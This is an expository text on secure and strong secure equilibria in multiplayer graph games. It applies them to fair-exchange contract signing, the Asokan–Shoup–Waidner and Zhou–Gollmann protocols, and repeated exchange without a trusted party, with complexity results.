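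Step 2 holds because δ depends on the game, which is consistent with the earlier point that no single change to the payoffs works for all games. *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) mentions a related technique from earlier work for finding an equilibrium when players cannot compare some outcomes. The technique ranks those outcomes as well, and every Nash equilibrium for the completed ranking is also one for the original preferences. The adjusted payoffs similarly rank all outcomes for the hostile preference order, although some outcomes tie.

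For three players with win-or-lose payoffs, d = 1 and R = 1, so δ = 1/6. Player 1 then ranks the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Player 1's adjusted payoff |
|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 1 |
| (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) | 5/6 |
| (1,1,1) | 2/3 |
| (0,0,0) | 0 |
| (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) | −1/6 |
| (0,1,1) | −1/3 |

Player 1 still ranks every outcome in which it wins above every outcome in which it loses. This δ is smaller than necessary, since any positive δ below 1/2 would give the same order. With two players, any positive δ below 1 works, and the expression 2·v1 − v2 corresponds to δ = 1/2.

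When the relay can forward only once, its two options give payoffs of (5/6, 5/6, −1/3) and (5/6, −1/3, 5/6). The relay gets 5/6 either way, so both options are Nash equilibria of the new game and secure in the original one. If the relay can also serve both stations, doing so would give it only 2/3, so it stops after one delivery.

### Proof of the continuity theorem: deleting moves

With continuous payoffs there may be no smallest difference d, so no δ is certain to be small enough. De Pril and colleagues therefore use a different method. A position's value for a player is still what the player can guarantee when all the others join forces, but it is now measured in the original payoffs.

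At every vertex, they delete each move that lowers the value for the player who owns the vertex. These deletions can raise a player's value, because the other players have fewer ways to harm that player, so a move that preserved the value before may now lower it. They delete such moves too, and repeat this without end. Since each vertex has finitely many moves, at least one survives at every vertex that the surviving moves can reach.

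In the signing game, Adélaïde and then Barthélémy decide whether to sign, and they earn money only if both do. The game shows why one round of elimination may not be enough. The first round eliminates Barthélémy's refusal after Adélaïde has signed, because signing would earn him money. Adélaïde's refusal survives, since Barthélémy could still refuse too. The second round eliminates her refusal as well, because her signature is now certain to earn money, and only the outcome in which both sign remains.

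In the game that remains, every player gets at least their value whatever anyone does. A player's own moves all preserve the value, the other players' moves cannot lower it, and chance leaves it the same on average. Continuity then ensures that the final payoff is no lower than the values along the way. De Pril and colleagues choose a strategy profile with the lowest total payoff among those that use only the surviving moves. Continuity and the finite number of moves at each vertex ensure that such a profile exists.

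If a player deviates from this profile using only surviving moves, the others hold the deviator to their value in the reduced game, so the deviation brings no gain. If a player makes a deleted move, the others punish them in the original game, and the deviator ends up strictly worse off. A deviation that does not lower the deviator's payoff must therefore use only surviving moves, except perhaps with probability zero. Such a deviation cannot lower the total payoff, because the profile already minimises it over the surviving moves. Since the deviator's own payoff is unchanged, the others' total cannot fall either, so the profile is sum-secure.

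This method and direct analysis give the same result for the first sender–relay game, in which the relay could forward, drop or jam. The first round eliminates jamming, because the relay can keep its buffer clear. The remaining outcomes, (1,1) and (0,1), have totals of 2 and 1. The method therefore selects (0,1), an equilibrium in which the relay succeeds and the sender fails.

### An equilibrium may leave specifications unmet

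It would be a mistake to read either theorem as a promise that the components can all succeed.

Suppose station 2 always gets the message and the relay decides only whether to send a copy to station 3. The relay's specification is to serve at least one station, so it chooses between (1,1,1) and (1,1,0). With δ = 1/6, its adjusted payoffs are 2/3 and 5/6. The only secure equilibrium is (1,1,0), which is also strongly secure. All three specifications could hold together, since the relay meets its own either way, but every definition selects the outcome in which station 3's specification fails.

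As in the earlier relay games, changing the specification solves the problem. If the relay has to serve both stations, it chooses between (1,1,1) and (0,1,0) and prefers (1,1,1), which is a winning secure equilibrium.

The constructions in the proofs need not produce a winning secure equilibrium, even when one exists. In the Büchi game with the shutdown vertex, each player can guarantee an adjusted payoff of 0 by shutting the machine down, and the other player can keep them from getting more. The construction for the finite-range theorem may therefore return the mutual shutdown, with payoffs (0,0), although the cooperative cycle gives (1,1).

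Neither theorem depends on the players being hostile. De Pril and colleagues remark that the proof for continuous payoffs also works if players break ties by trying to lower any bounded continuous function of all the payoffs. If that function is the negative of the total payoff, the players are friendly because they try to raise the total, and the relay then sends the copy to station 3. The existence of equilibria is therefore a weak argument for preferring the hostile order to a friendly one.

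Brihaye and Markey (2014), in *Solutions concepts for collective adaptive systems*, describe the existence proof as non-constructive and ask how to compute "interesting" secure equilibria. On a finite graph with ω-regular objectives, the construction for the finite-range theorem can be turned into an algorithm, because guaranteeing an adjusted payoff of at least r is an ω-regular objective. Bruyère and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, prove that a Nash equilibrium always exists if an automaton can examine the two plays separately and the preferences are reflexive and transitive. The hostile order meets these conditions if each outcome also counts as at least as good as itself. They also show that if an equilibrium exists, then one exists whose strategies need only finite memory, so finite programs can carry it out.

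### Deciding which players can win

Since a secure equilibrium always exists in these games, a designer has to ask for one with particular winners. Mizuno and colleagues study this problem for any number of players, using the preference order. With two players, it was enough to divide the vertices into four sets, each with its own best outcome. With more players there may be several incomparable outcomes at one vertex, so the algorithm takes the required payoff profile as part of its input:

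1. For each player, find the vertices from which all the others together can stop that player from reaching an outcome that the player prefers to the required one. Keep only the vertices that pass this test for every player.
2. Within these vertices, search for an infinite path that gives exactly the required payoffs.

The players follow the path, and if one of them leaves it, the others retaliate together. If the player who leaves is supposed to win, the others must prevent every outcome in which that player still wins, nobody on the list of losers wins, and somebody on the list of winners loses. If that player is supposed to lose, the others must also prevent that player from winning.

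An example from Mizuno and colleagues has three players with Büchi objectives, all of whom can win:

| Vertex | Who moves | Possible moves | Who needs to visit it infinitely often |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | player 1 | s1, s2 or s3 | player 2 |
| s1 | player 2 | s2, s0 or s4 | player 3 |
| s2 | player 3 | s0, s1 or s5 | player 1 |
| s3 | no choice | stays on s3 | player 3 |
| s4 | no choice | stays on s4 | player 1 |
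| s5 | no choice | stays on s5 | player 2 |

A player with two target vertices wins if the play visits either one infinitely often. All three players win if the play repeats the cycle s0, s1, s2. Player 1 could move straight from s0 to s2, skipping s1, which is player 3's only target on the cycle. But player 3 controls s2 and can respond by moving the token to s5, where players 1 and 3 lose and player 2 wins.

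The other two shortcuts work the same way. If player 2 moves back from s1 to s0, player 1 moves to s3, and if player 3 moves back from s2 to s1, player 2 moves to s4. In each case the injured player has the next move and can make the deviator lose. The outcome (1,1,1) is therefore secure, and since everyone wins, it is also strongly secure. The algorithm gives the same result. It removes s3, s4 and s5, because in each of them one player wins alone and the others can no longer prevent it, and then finds the cycle in the remaining states.

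Mizuno and colleagues prove the following bounds, where the number of players is part of the input:

| Objectives | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | co-NP | P-hard |
| co-Büchi | NP | P-hard |
| parity | PSPACE | NP-hard and co-NP-hard |

The upper bounds in the first two rows can be lowered to polynomial time. Suppose player w is required to win in a game with Büchi objectives. If w's target is visited infinitely often, the other players must ensure that every required winner's target is too, or that some required loser's target is. A counter can track visits to the required winners' targets one after another, accepting a visit to a required loser's target in place of any of them. Completing a round of the counter gets priority 0, w's target gets 1 and everything else gets 2. This gives a parity game with three priorities, on a graph that is larger only by a factor equal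 to the number of required winners. Required losers and co-Büchi objectives lead to similar games. Together with the lower bounds, this makes the problem P-complete for Büchi and for co-Büchi objectives. For parity objectives, the gap between the upper and lower bounds remains.

### Secure equilibria after every history

The punishments in both existence proofs may not be credible, since the punishers ignore their own payoffs. One could instead require the strategies to form a secure equilibrium after every history. De Pril and colleagues note that the finite-range theorem does not extend to this requirement, because some games with finitely many payoffs and no chance moves lack even an ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium. They left the question open for continuous payoffs.

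For finite graphs, an algorithm can answer the question for each game individually. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026) considers preferences that automata can decide by examining the two plays separately, such as the hostile order. Deciding whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium meets given constraints is EXPTIME-complete, even for two players, so the worst case takes exponential time. The problem remains EXPTIME-complete if each player has only a fixed number of possible payoffs, whereas the corresponding problem for Nash equilibria is then PSPACE-complete.

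## Signing a contract over a network with a trusted third party

Suppose two companies have agreed on the text of a contract and want to sign it by sending messages over a network. Whoever sends a signature first may get nothing back. This problem is called *fair exchange*, and a protocol is *fair* if either both sides get what they expect or neither does. In the house sale example in *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol* (Shmatikov and Mitchell, 2000), Bob should not be able to collect Alice's money if she cannot obtain the deed.

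A protocol that never exchanges anything is fair, so *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, also requires that the exchange succeed if both parties are honest and want it to, and that an honest party eventually reach a definite end, either success or abort. Contract signing also requires *non-repudiation*, which means that neither signer can later deny having taken part. Each signer therefore needs evidence of the other's participation that a judge would accept.

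### Why two signers cannot manage alone

No protocol between only the two signers can guarantee fairness. Torabi Dashti and Mauw's *Fair Exchange* traces this result to Even and Yacobi and, independently, to Rabin. In any such protocol, some message is the first that lets one signer produce the other's signature. Only the receiver learns anything from a message, so at that point the receiver has the sender's signature but the sender still lacks the receiver's. A dishonest receiver can stop there, however fast the network is.

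The problem arises even when both signers are honest. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a signer cannot tell a slow partner from one whose computer has crashed, and Pagnia and Gärtner proved in 1999 that fair exchange between two parties is then impossible. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) shows that even with synchronous communication, fair exchange requires an identified process that all the others trust in advance. These results concern exact guarantees. Some early protocols are approximately fair because they reveal the signatures a few bits at a time, so that neither signer is ever far ahead, but they need many messages and signers with similar computing power.

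The last step of a direct exchange has the same structure as the founding game, with the first signer as the sender and the second as the relay. If each wants only the other's signature, the only secure outcome is that neither signs. In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing*, Chatterjee and Raman use this argument to show that neither competitive nor assume-guarantee synthesis has a solution without a third party.

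A *trusted third party* can solve the problem by collecting the signatures and passing them on only when it has both. This is inefficient because the third party has to take part in every exchange. In an *optimistic* protocol, the signers deal with each other directly and contact the third party only if something goes wrong, which for Asokan, Shoup and Waidner means that a signer cheats or crashes. Brice adds that the third party needs enough leverage to enforce the exchange. In contract signing, this can be the right to issue a substitute for a missing signature, provided that courts accept it.

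### The messages and the objectives

Chatterjee and Raman call the signers the originator, O, and the recipient, R. If all goes well, they exchange four messages:

1. O sends an offer.
2. R replies that he intends to sign.
3. O sends her signature.
4. R sends his signature.

Either signer can ask the third party to *resolve* the exchange by issuing substitute signatures. To do so, R must have O's offer, and O must have R's reply. O can also ask the third party to *abort* the exchange. The third party then issues abort tokens, which confirm that it will not resolve the exchange.

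The objectives are formulas of temporal logic, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Write sigR if O has received R's own signature, subR if she has received a substitute for it, and abO if she has received an abort token. Likewise, sigO, subO and abR describe what R has received. In this notation, O's objective is

◇offer ∧ (◇sigR ∨ (◇subR ∧ □¬abO) ∨ (◇abO ∧ □¬sigO ∧ □¬subO)).

O must make an offer, and then one of three things must happen. She gets R's signature, or she gets a substitute for it and never gets an abort token, or she gets an abort token and R never gets her signature or a substitute for it. R's objective is the same with the roles exchanged, except that it applies only if he receives an offer.

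The third party must answer requests and treat the signers alike. If it sends one of them a substitute, it must send the other one too and never issue abort tokens:

□(subO ⇒ (◇subR ∧ □¬abO ∧ □¬abR)).

If it sends one of them an abort token, it must send the other one too and never issue substitutes:

□(abO ⇒ (◇abR ∧ □¬subO ∧ □¬subR)).

Two more formulas exchange the roles of O and R.

If all three objectives hold, the exchange is fair. Suppose R gets O's signature or a substitute for it. If O sent her signature, she can no longer meet her objective in the third way, so she must get R's signature or a substitute. If the third party sent R a substitute, its objective requires it to send O one as well. The same argument applies if O gets R's signature or a substitute.

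### Why cooperative and competitive synthesis fail

Cooperative synthesis accepts a protocol in which the signers exchange an offer and a reply, each then asks the third party to resolve, and the third party answers only the signer who asked. This works if both ask. But R can ask as soon as he has the offer and never send a reply. He then gets a substitute for O's signature, while O cannot ask for one because she has no reply to show.

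Competitive synthesis has no solution because R would have to succeed against every behaviour of O and the third party. If R replies, the third party can give O a substitute for R's signature and then tell R that the exchange is aborted. If R does nothing, O can also do nothing, and the offer stays open forever. Assume-guarantee synthesis requires R to succeed only if the other two do, so it disregards these cases, in each of which O or the third party violates its own objective.

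### What the solutions have in common

Chatterjee and Raman show that the assume-guarantee conditions impose a few simple rules:

- The third party must send its first answer to both signers, as two abort tokens or two substitutes, and must never send the other kind afterwards.
- O must not ask for an abort before making an offer or after sending her signature, and must not send her signature after asking for an abort. Otherwise R could have her signature while the third party refuses her a substitute for his.
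- Neither O nor the third party may wait forever.

R needs no rules of his own, because any behaviour that satisfies the other two objectives satisfies his too.

Every solution is also provably *attack-free*, meaning that no group of participants can violate someone else's objective while meeting all of their own. For groups of two, this is the assume-guarantee condition for the third participant. For a single attacker, it does not follow from the conditions in general. Suppose player 1 can choose between the payoffs (1,1,1) and (1,0,0) and nobody else moves. The conditions for players 2 and 3 hold because each requires that player's objective to be met only when the other two are, yet player 1 can violate both objectives while still meeting its own. This cannot happen in contract signing because the rules prevent the signers from violating the third party's objective, so R's or O's condition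 can never hold merely because that objective fails.

A solution may satisfy all three objectives and still be useless because nobody signs anything. This happens if O makes an offer and then always aborts. It also happens if the signers can abort but not resolve, since O can't safely send her signature first. The designer therefore has to add the requirement that at least one run ends with both signatures exchanged.

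### Testing three published protocols

Chatterjee and Raman test three protocols that use the same four messages and differ in what the third party does:

| Protocol | Who gets the first answer | O asks to abort after R has resolved | O asks to abort after resolving herself | Solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer–Markowitch | both signers | no reply | no reply | yes |
| Asokan–Shoup–Waidner, for certified mail | whoever asked | invitation to resolve | abort token | no |
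| Garay–Jakobsson–MacKenzie | whoever asked | substitute for R's signature | substitute for R's signature | no |

Kremer and Markowitch's protocol follows all the rules, so synthesis could have found it. It is the least restricted solution, with a third party that stays silent after its first answer.

The other two fail for the same formal reason. If O asks for an abort, the third party sends a token only to her. The signers can still exchange signatures afterwards, in which case both succeed, but the third party has violated its objective by treating them differently. This breaks the condition that the third party succeeds if the signers do.

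The failure of Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie's protocol seems to be due to a fault in the specification rather than in the protocol. In one run that the study counts against the protocol, R receives O's signature and stops, and O obtains a substitute for R's signature. Both signers then have what they need, so R has no reason to ask for a substitute. The third party fails its objective only because it has not sent R one. Chatterjee and Raman agree that the protocol is fair to both signers, and they mention that one could weaken the third party's objective.

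### A dishonest run through the certified mail protocol

The Asokan–Shoup–Waidner protocol also has a real flaw, which Kremer and Raskin had already found. O can exploit it as follows:

1. O sends an offer, and R replies.
2. O does not send her signature. She asks the third party to resolve and gets a substitute for R's signature.
3. She then asks it to abort. The third party checks whether R has resolved, but not whether she has, and sends her an abort token.
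4. R has waited in vain for O's signature and asks the third party to resolve. Its records show an abort, so he gets an abort token.

O now has a contract signed by R, and R has only a token stating that there is no contract. R's objective fails because an abort satisfies it only if O never gets his signature. The third party's objective fails because it issued both a substitute and abort tokens. O's objective holds because she has an abort token and R never gets her signature.

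The payoffs for O, R and the third party are therefore (1,0,0), compared with (1,1,1) in an honest exchange. O has lowered both of the others' payoffs without lowering her own, which every version of secure equilibrium forbids. The assume-guarantee conditions allow this run, because R's failure excuses the third party's and vice versa. The protocol fails the test because of the harmless run in which the signers change their minds.

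Whether this run counts as an attack also depends on a detail of O's objective. According to the study's text, O should fail if she has both a substitute and an abort token, but the formula omits this condition. If the formula included it, the payoffs would be (0,0,0) and the run would no longer count as an attack.

R can also cheat by asking the third party to resolve right after the offer, without replying to O. He then gets a substitute for O's signature. When O gives up waiting and asks for an abort, the third party invites her to resolve instead, which she cannot do without R's reply. The protocol allows the same outcome when both signers are honest but the network loses R's reply. The honest case does violate the assume-guarantee condition that all three succeed together when they follow the protocol.

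### A protocol in which both signers can back out

In all three published protocols, O can ask for an abort but R cannot. Once R has replied, he cannot withdraw, and if he ignores O's signature, she can have the contract resolved. Chatterjee and Raman studied the solutions their prototype generated and used them to design a protocol in which R can ask for an abort too.

The third party cannot simply grant R's request, because O may already have sent her signature. It first asks O whether she wants the contract resolved. If she says yes within a fixed time, both get substitutes, and otherwise both get abort tokens. O's abort request takes effect at once if it arrives first, so the protocol is not perfectly symmetric.

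The new protocol is attack-free only if the third party follows these steps exactly. A third party that skipped the question and aborted immediately would still meet its objective, but R might end up with O's signature while O has only a token. So the protocol does not satisfy the original assume-guarantee conditions, which allow the third party to do anything its unfinished program permits.

### How much depends on the assumptions

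Messages between the signers may get lost, but the study assumes that every message to or from the third party eventually arrives. Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain that optimistic protocols need this assumption even if everyone is honest. The new protocol also requires these messages to arrive within a known time. If the question to O arrives too late, the third party aborts even though O's signature is on its way to R. Chatterjee and Raman concede that this requirement may be impractical.

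The set of messages is finite, and each message is a single unit that its receiver can check. This keeps the game small, and it can be solved in time quadratic in its size. But the model leaves out attacks that depend on the contents of messages, so synthesis can neither find them nor rule them out. Shmatikov and Mitchell had found such attacks, which reuse old messages, against both the Asokan–Shoup–Waidner and the Garay–Jakobsson–MacKenzie protocols.

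The objectives also describe only how an exchange ends. After R has replied, O can choose whether to complete the contract or abort it, and can look for a better offer in the meantime. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, prove that every fair, optimistic and timely protocol gives someone this kind of advantage over a signer who prefers not to involve the third party. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie use a special signature so that O at least cannot prove to outsiders that R is willing to sign. The objectives leave out fees as well. If the third party charges, O can stall and make R pay for a resolution even though all three objectives hold. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) criticises earlier work on fair exchange for ignoring the cost of involving a third party.

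The remaining assumption is that nobody gives up their own goal to harm someone else. In an example from Torabi Dashti and Mauw, Alice tears a 100-euro note in half, gives one half to a taxi driver and promises him the other on arrival. After the ride, she could keep her half out of spite and lose nothing, because half a note is worthless. The driver could also spite her by refusing to drive once she has torn the note, but he would lose his fare. Secure equilibrium rejects this arrangement because of what Alice might do, and ignores the driver's possible refusal.

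In the Kremer–Markowitch protocol, the signers don't need this assumption about each other as long as the third party follows its rules. If O's signature does not arrive, R asks the third party to resolve and gets either a substitute for it or an abort token, which guarantees O has no contract. O can abort if R does not reply, and can resolve if R replies but does not sign. Each signer therefore meets their objective even if the other is willing to give up their own. Competitive synthesis fails only because it also treats the third party as an adversary.

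The assumption therefore matters only for the third party, which must not break its own rules to help one signer cheat the other. A signer can't prevent this but may be able to prove it. Shmatikov and Mitchell call the requirement that such cheating be provable *accountability*. An honest third party never issues both a substitute signature and an abort token for the same contract, so if O takes R to court with a substitute signature, R can show his abort token and prove that the third party cheated.

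## Repeated exchange among three agents with no trusted party: security against coalitions

The signers in a contract protocol have to trust the third party not to help one of them cheat the other. Brice considers agents who can trust no one in this way, and relies instead on their interest in future dealings. A ride-sharing company, for example, can mediate between drivers and passengers because it would lose its business if it became known for cheating them.

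### Three traders and no referee

Adélaïde, Barthélémy and Capucine each have infinitely many items to send to each of the other two. One agent *scams* another by receiving an item and never sending the one owed in return. An agent loses if somebody scams them. Otherwise, they win if they receive items from both partners forever or if they have scammed somebody. This assumption is pessimistic because a single scam makes up for the loss of all future trade.

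Under this assumption, direct exchange fails as it does between two signers. If Barthélémy's item arrives first, Adélaïde can keep it and send nothing. She will already have won by the time he stops trading with her.

The agents therefore take turns as intermediary. Adélaïde and Barthélémy each give Capucine an item addressed to the other, and she passes the items on once she has both. Adélaïde then does the same for the other two, and then Barthélémy does. Only items addressed to an agent count towards that agent's objective, so an intermediary gains nothing by keeping the others' items.

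Suppose Capucine gives Barthélémy's item to Adélaïde, who has sent nothing. Barthélémy stops trading with both of them, with these results:

| Agent | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Adélaïde | has received an item without paying for it | 1 |
| Barthélémy | has sent an item and gets nothing for it | 0 |
| Capucine | has scammed nobody and never receives another item from Barthélémy | 0 |

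Capucine would have won by staying honest, so she has no reason to help. Adélaïde can't compensate her either, because Capucine could now win only by scamming Adélaïde, who would then lose.

Barthélémy has already lost, so refusing to trade does not make his outcome worse. He also does not need to find out who is guilty. If Capucine is honest and still has his item because Adélaïde sent nothing, then Adélaïde has scammed nobody, and she loses once Barthélémy stops trading with her.

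The order of the exchanges matters. If Barthélémy hands over two items at once, giving Capucine the one for Adélaïde and Adélaïde the one for Capucine, the two women can swap these items and send him nothing. Both have then scammed him, so both win, and his refusal to trade hurts neither. The agents can prevent this by finishing each exchange before they start the next.

The threat also works only if the trade has no known end. In a final exchange, Capucine would have nothing to lose by helping Adélaïde, so Barthélémy should not take part. The exchange before it then becomes the final one, and the same argument rules out every earlier exchange.

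### Strong secure equilibrium

Let v be the payoff profile before some players change their strategies together, and v′ the profile afterwards. The change is a *harmful deviation* of the coalition C if

v_i′ ≥ v_i for every player i in C, and v_j′ < v_j for some player j outside C.

A *strong secure equilibrium* (SSE) is a strategy profile from which no coalition of any size has a harmful deviation. The trading protocol with one exchange at a time is an SSE. An agent who cheats alone scams nobody and loses the others' trade. Two agents can scam the third only at the expense of the one who helps. A coalition of all three has no outsider to harm.

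The protocol in which Barthélémy hands over two items at once is a strongly secure equilibrium, the strict single-deviator notion from the relay with two stations, but it is not an SSE. An honest intermediary releases an item only in return for another, so neither Adélaïde nor Capucine can scam Barthélémy by acting alone. A strongly secure equilibrium protects each agent from any single other agent, but not from two acting together.

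In another respect the definition of an SSE is weaker than the earlier ones. It rules out only deviations that harm an outsider, so a player may still be able to improve their own payoff without hurting anyone. In a game with a single player, every strategy is an SSE, even one that loses when another would guarantee a win. In the first sender–relay game, the profile in which the sender hands over the message and the relay jams is also an SSE but not a Nash equilibrium.

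Brice presents the concept as a combination of secure equilibrium and *strong equilibrium*, in which no coalition can profit by deviating together. But an SSE need not be a strong equilibrium. In the signing game, if neither Adélaïde nor Barthélémy ever signs the document, the two could profit by both signing, yet nobody can harm anybody, so the profile is an SSE. An SSE in which everyone wins is also a Nash equilibrium, a strong equilibrium and a strongly secure equilibrium, because no payoff can rise.

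Some games have no SSE. For example, in the game where the relay can serve only one of its two stations, every profile already fails the test for single deviators.

*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) specifies for each agent the outcomes that *wrong* that agent. It treats a protocol as a set of strategy profiles, because instructions such as "wait between 1 and 7 time units before sending" leave agents some freedom. An *attack* is a deviation by an alliance that wrongs an outsider but no member of the alliance. If each agent wins whenever the outcome does not wrong them, then a protocol has no attack exactly when each of its profiles is a strong secure equilibrium (SSE) in which everyone wins.

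### Hostile agents, trusted agents and the network

An SSE appears to assume that every attacker has something to lose. The designer can change this through the objectives:

- A fully hostile agent has an objective that always holds. It never loses, so it can join any coalition at no cost.
- A fully trusted agent loses whenever any other agent loses. If everyone wins to begin with, this agent cannot belong to a coalition that harms an outsider, because it would be harmed too.

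Worst-case verification is therefore a special case. If one of two players is fully hostile, an SSE in which both win exists exactly when the other player has a strategy that wins whatever the hostile player does.

Brice and colleagues let the communication network help any attacker by delaying messages for as long as it likes, but it must deliver each one eventually. A finite graph that allows arbitrary delays also contains plays in which a message never arrives, so the payoffs have to rule these out. The network wins if it delivers everything, and any other agent loses only if the outcome wrongs them and the network has delivered everything. If the network's strategy dropped a message in some situation, the other agents could together bring about that situation, and they would all win while the network lost. This would be a harmful deviation, so in an SSE in which everyone wins, the network's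 strategy always delivers.

### The Zhou–Gollmann protocol

Brice and colleagues apply this model to a protocol by Zhou and Gollmann, in which Alice sends Bob a message. She should end up with proof that he received it, and he with proof that she sent it. The protocol is optimistic and normally has four steps:

1. Alice sends the message in encrypted form, with signed evidence that it comes from her.
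2. Bob returns a signed receipt.
3. Alice sends the key, again with signed evidence.
4. Bob returns a signed receipt for the key.

After the third step, Bob can read the message and has his full proof, but Alice lacks the second receipt. If it does not arrive, she sends the key to the third party, which publishes it with a signed confirmation. This confirmation can replace Alice's missing receipt and also Bob's evidence for the key, if he never got it. Alice sets a deadline in her first message, after which the third party no longer accepts the key, so Bob does not have to wait forever.

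An outcome wrongs Alice if Bob eventually has his full proof and she never has hers, and it wrongs Bob in the reverse case. It wrongs the third party if it wrongs Alice or Bob, which makes the third party a fully trusted agent. Each vertex of the game graph records whose turn it is and which of eleven events have happened, such as Bob sending a receipt or Alice receiving it, so the graph has at most 2¹¹ × 4 = 8,192 vertices.

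The protocol's steps show why it is safe. Suppose Alice and the network conspire against Bob. To get her full proof, Alice needs his first receipt, which he sends only after the encrypted message has arrived. She also needs either his second receipt, which he sends only after he has the key, or the confirmation, which he can get too. Either way, Bob has his full proof as well.

Suppose Bob and the network conspire against Alice. She sends the key only after she has the first receipt, so from then on she can lack only the second. She can replace the second receipt with the confirmation if she asks before the deadline. If the network delays the first receipt for too long, she never sends the key, so neither she nor Bob has a full proof and nobody is wronged.

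Kremer and Raskin had verified this protocol with a logic for describing what groups of agents can enforce. They had to work out which coalitions were dangerous and write formulas to match. According to Brice and colleagues, these formulas together are equivalent to requiring an SSE. In the newer method, the designer specifies only what wrongs each agent, what the network must do and what counts as a successful run, because the definition of an SSE covers the coalitions.

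### The deviator game

To construct a safe protocol, a designer has to find an SSE with a given payoff profile x. The play should often meet a further condition as well, for instance that nobody calls the third party. Brice turns this search into a zero-sum game between two new players, *Prover* and *Challenger*, adapting a construction that Brenguier had used for a related kind of equilibrium. Prover tries to show that a suitable SSE exists, and Challenger tries to refute her. They move the token through the original graph together and keep a list D of the players who have deviated:

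| Position | Who moves | Move | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| token on u, list D | Prover | proposes an edge from u to v | that edge, list D |
| edge from u to v, list D | Challenger | accepts | token on v, list D |
| edge from u to v, list D | Challenger | moves the token to another neighbour w of u | token on w, and the owner of u joins D |

The token begins on the starting vertex with D empty, and no player ever leaves D. If D stays empty throughout the infinite play, Prover wins if the payoffs are x and the play meets the further condition. If D is not empty, Challenger wins if every player in D gets at least their payoff in x and some player outside D gets less than theirs, and Prover wins otherwise.

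In the trading example, x is (1,1,1) and Prover proposes the moves of the protocol with one exchange at a time. Challenger has Adélaïde keep her item when she should send it, so she joins D. Challenger then has Capucine give Barthélémy's item to Adélaïde when she should keep it, so she joins D too. From then on, Prover proposes that Barthélémy send nothing. If Challenger accepts this, the payoffs are (1,0,0), and Prover wins because Capucine is in D and has lost. If Prover had proposed that Barthélémy hand over two items at once, Challenger could have reached (1,0,1) with the same list D and won.

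Prover has a winning strategy exactly when a suitable SSE exists. Suppose first that such an SSE exists. Prover always proposes the move that the SSE prescribes after the moves so far. If Challenger accepts every proposal, the result is the play of the SSE, and Prover wins. If he refuses some proposals, the players outside D have still followed the SSE, so the players in D could have produced the same play by deviating together. This deviation is not harmful, so either somebody in D gets less than in x or nobody outside D does, and Prover wins.

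For the converse, suppose that Prover has a winning strategy. This strategy defines a strategy profile in which the player to move always takes the edge that Prover would propose. The moves made so far determine which proposals Challenger has refused, and therefore D. If Challenger refuses nothing, the play has payoffs x and meets the further condition, because Prover's strategy wins. If some coalition had a harmful deviation from this profile, Challenger could refuse exactly where the deviating play departs from Prover's proposals. D would then contain only members of the coalition. None of them would be worse off, but some outsider would be, so Challenger would win, which contradicts the assumption that Prover's strategy is winning.

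### How hard it is to find or check a safe protocol

With n players there are 2ⁿ possible lists D, so the deviator game can be exponentially larger than the original. For parity objectives, Brice solves it in polynomial space by using the fact that D only grows. While D stays the same, the game has only polynomially many positions. When a move by Challenger would add a player to D, the algorithm first solves the game for the larger list, then replaces the move with an immediate win for the winner of that game. These computations are nested at most n deep. The play before the move can be ignored because parity objectives depend only on what happens infinitely often.

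The problem is also PSPACE-hard. The proof turns a formula such as "there is an x₁ such that for all x₂ …", followed by a list of clauses, into a game. The players are Solver, Opponent and one player for each literal (a variable or its negation). Solver chooses the values of the "there is" variables and Opponent those of the "for all" variables. After each choice, the player for the chosen literal can end the game with a win for everyone or let it continue.

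If they all continue, Opponent loses, and Solver has to keep naming one literal from each clause. Naming a literal infinitely often makes the player for its negation lose. Solver and the players for the chosen literals can therefore make Opponent lose without losing themselves exactly when Solver can make the formula true whatever Opponent chooses. An SSE in which everyone wins exists only if the formula is false.

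The problem becomes EXPTIME-complete if a separate parity automaton defines each player's objective. The algorithm then has to run all the automata alongside the deviator game, and the number of combinations of their states grows exponentially with the number of players. For the lower bound, Brice starts from a zero-sum game in which Adélaïde has to satisfy n automata at once against Barthélémy. Solving such games is EXPTIME-hard. He adds one player for each automaton, who wins if it accepts. Before the original game starts, each added player can either end play with a win for everyone or let it continue. Adélaïde always wins, and Barthélémy loses if the original game is played. She and the n players can therefore harm him without loss to themselves exactly when she can satisfy all the automata.

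Checking an existing protocol can be easier, because the moves of everyone outside the coalition are already fixed. Brice and colleagues look for a path that follows the protocol and a second path that leaves it only through moves by players who end up no worse off, while someone else ends up worse off.

| Question | Parity objectives | Objectives given by automata |
|---|---|---|
| Does an SSE with payoffs x exist? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
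| Is a protocol written as one program an SSE? | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is a protocol written as one program per agent an SSE? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

When the number of players is fixed, all the checking problems take polynomial time, and so does finding an SSE if the number of priorities is also fixed. Brice shows that finding an SSE is at least as hard as solving a parity game when only the number of players is fixed. *Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games* also proves that deciding membership in W11 is NP-hard. This is a stronger obstacle to finding an SSE, because a vertex is in W11 exactly when the two players have an SSE in which both win.

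### Doomsday equilibria

*Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games* introduced a stricter protection against coalitions ten years before the work on SSEs. In a *doomsday equilibrium* everyone wins, and if any coalition deviates and makes even one player lose, everyone loses. Formally, for each player i, every play in which i follows their strategy must either satisfy i's objective or violate the objectives of all players.

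In one example, three players share information in rounds, and each needs to receive some from at least one of the others infinitely often. They all send until somebody deviates, and then the others stop sending for good. A player who follows this rule can lose only if the other two eventually stop sending, and then everyone loses. There is also a doomsday equilibrium in which players 2 and 3 send and player 1 never does, so the concept protects players from losing without making them contribute equally.

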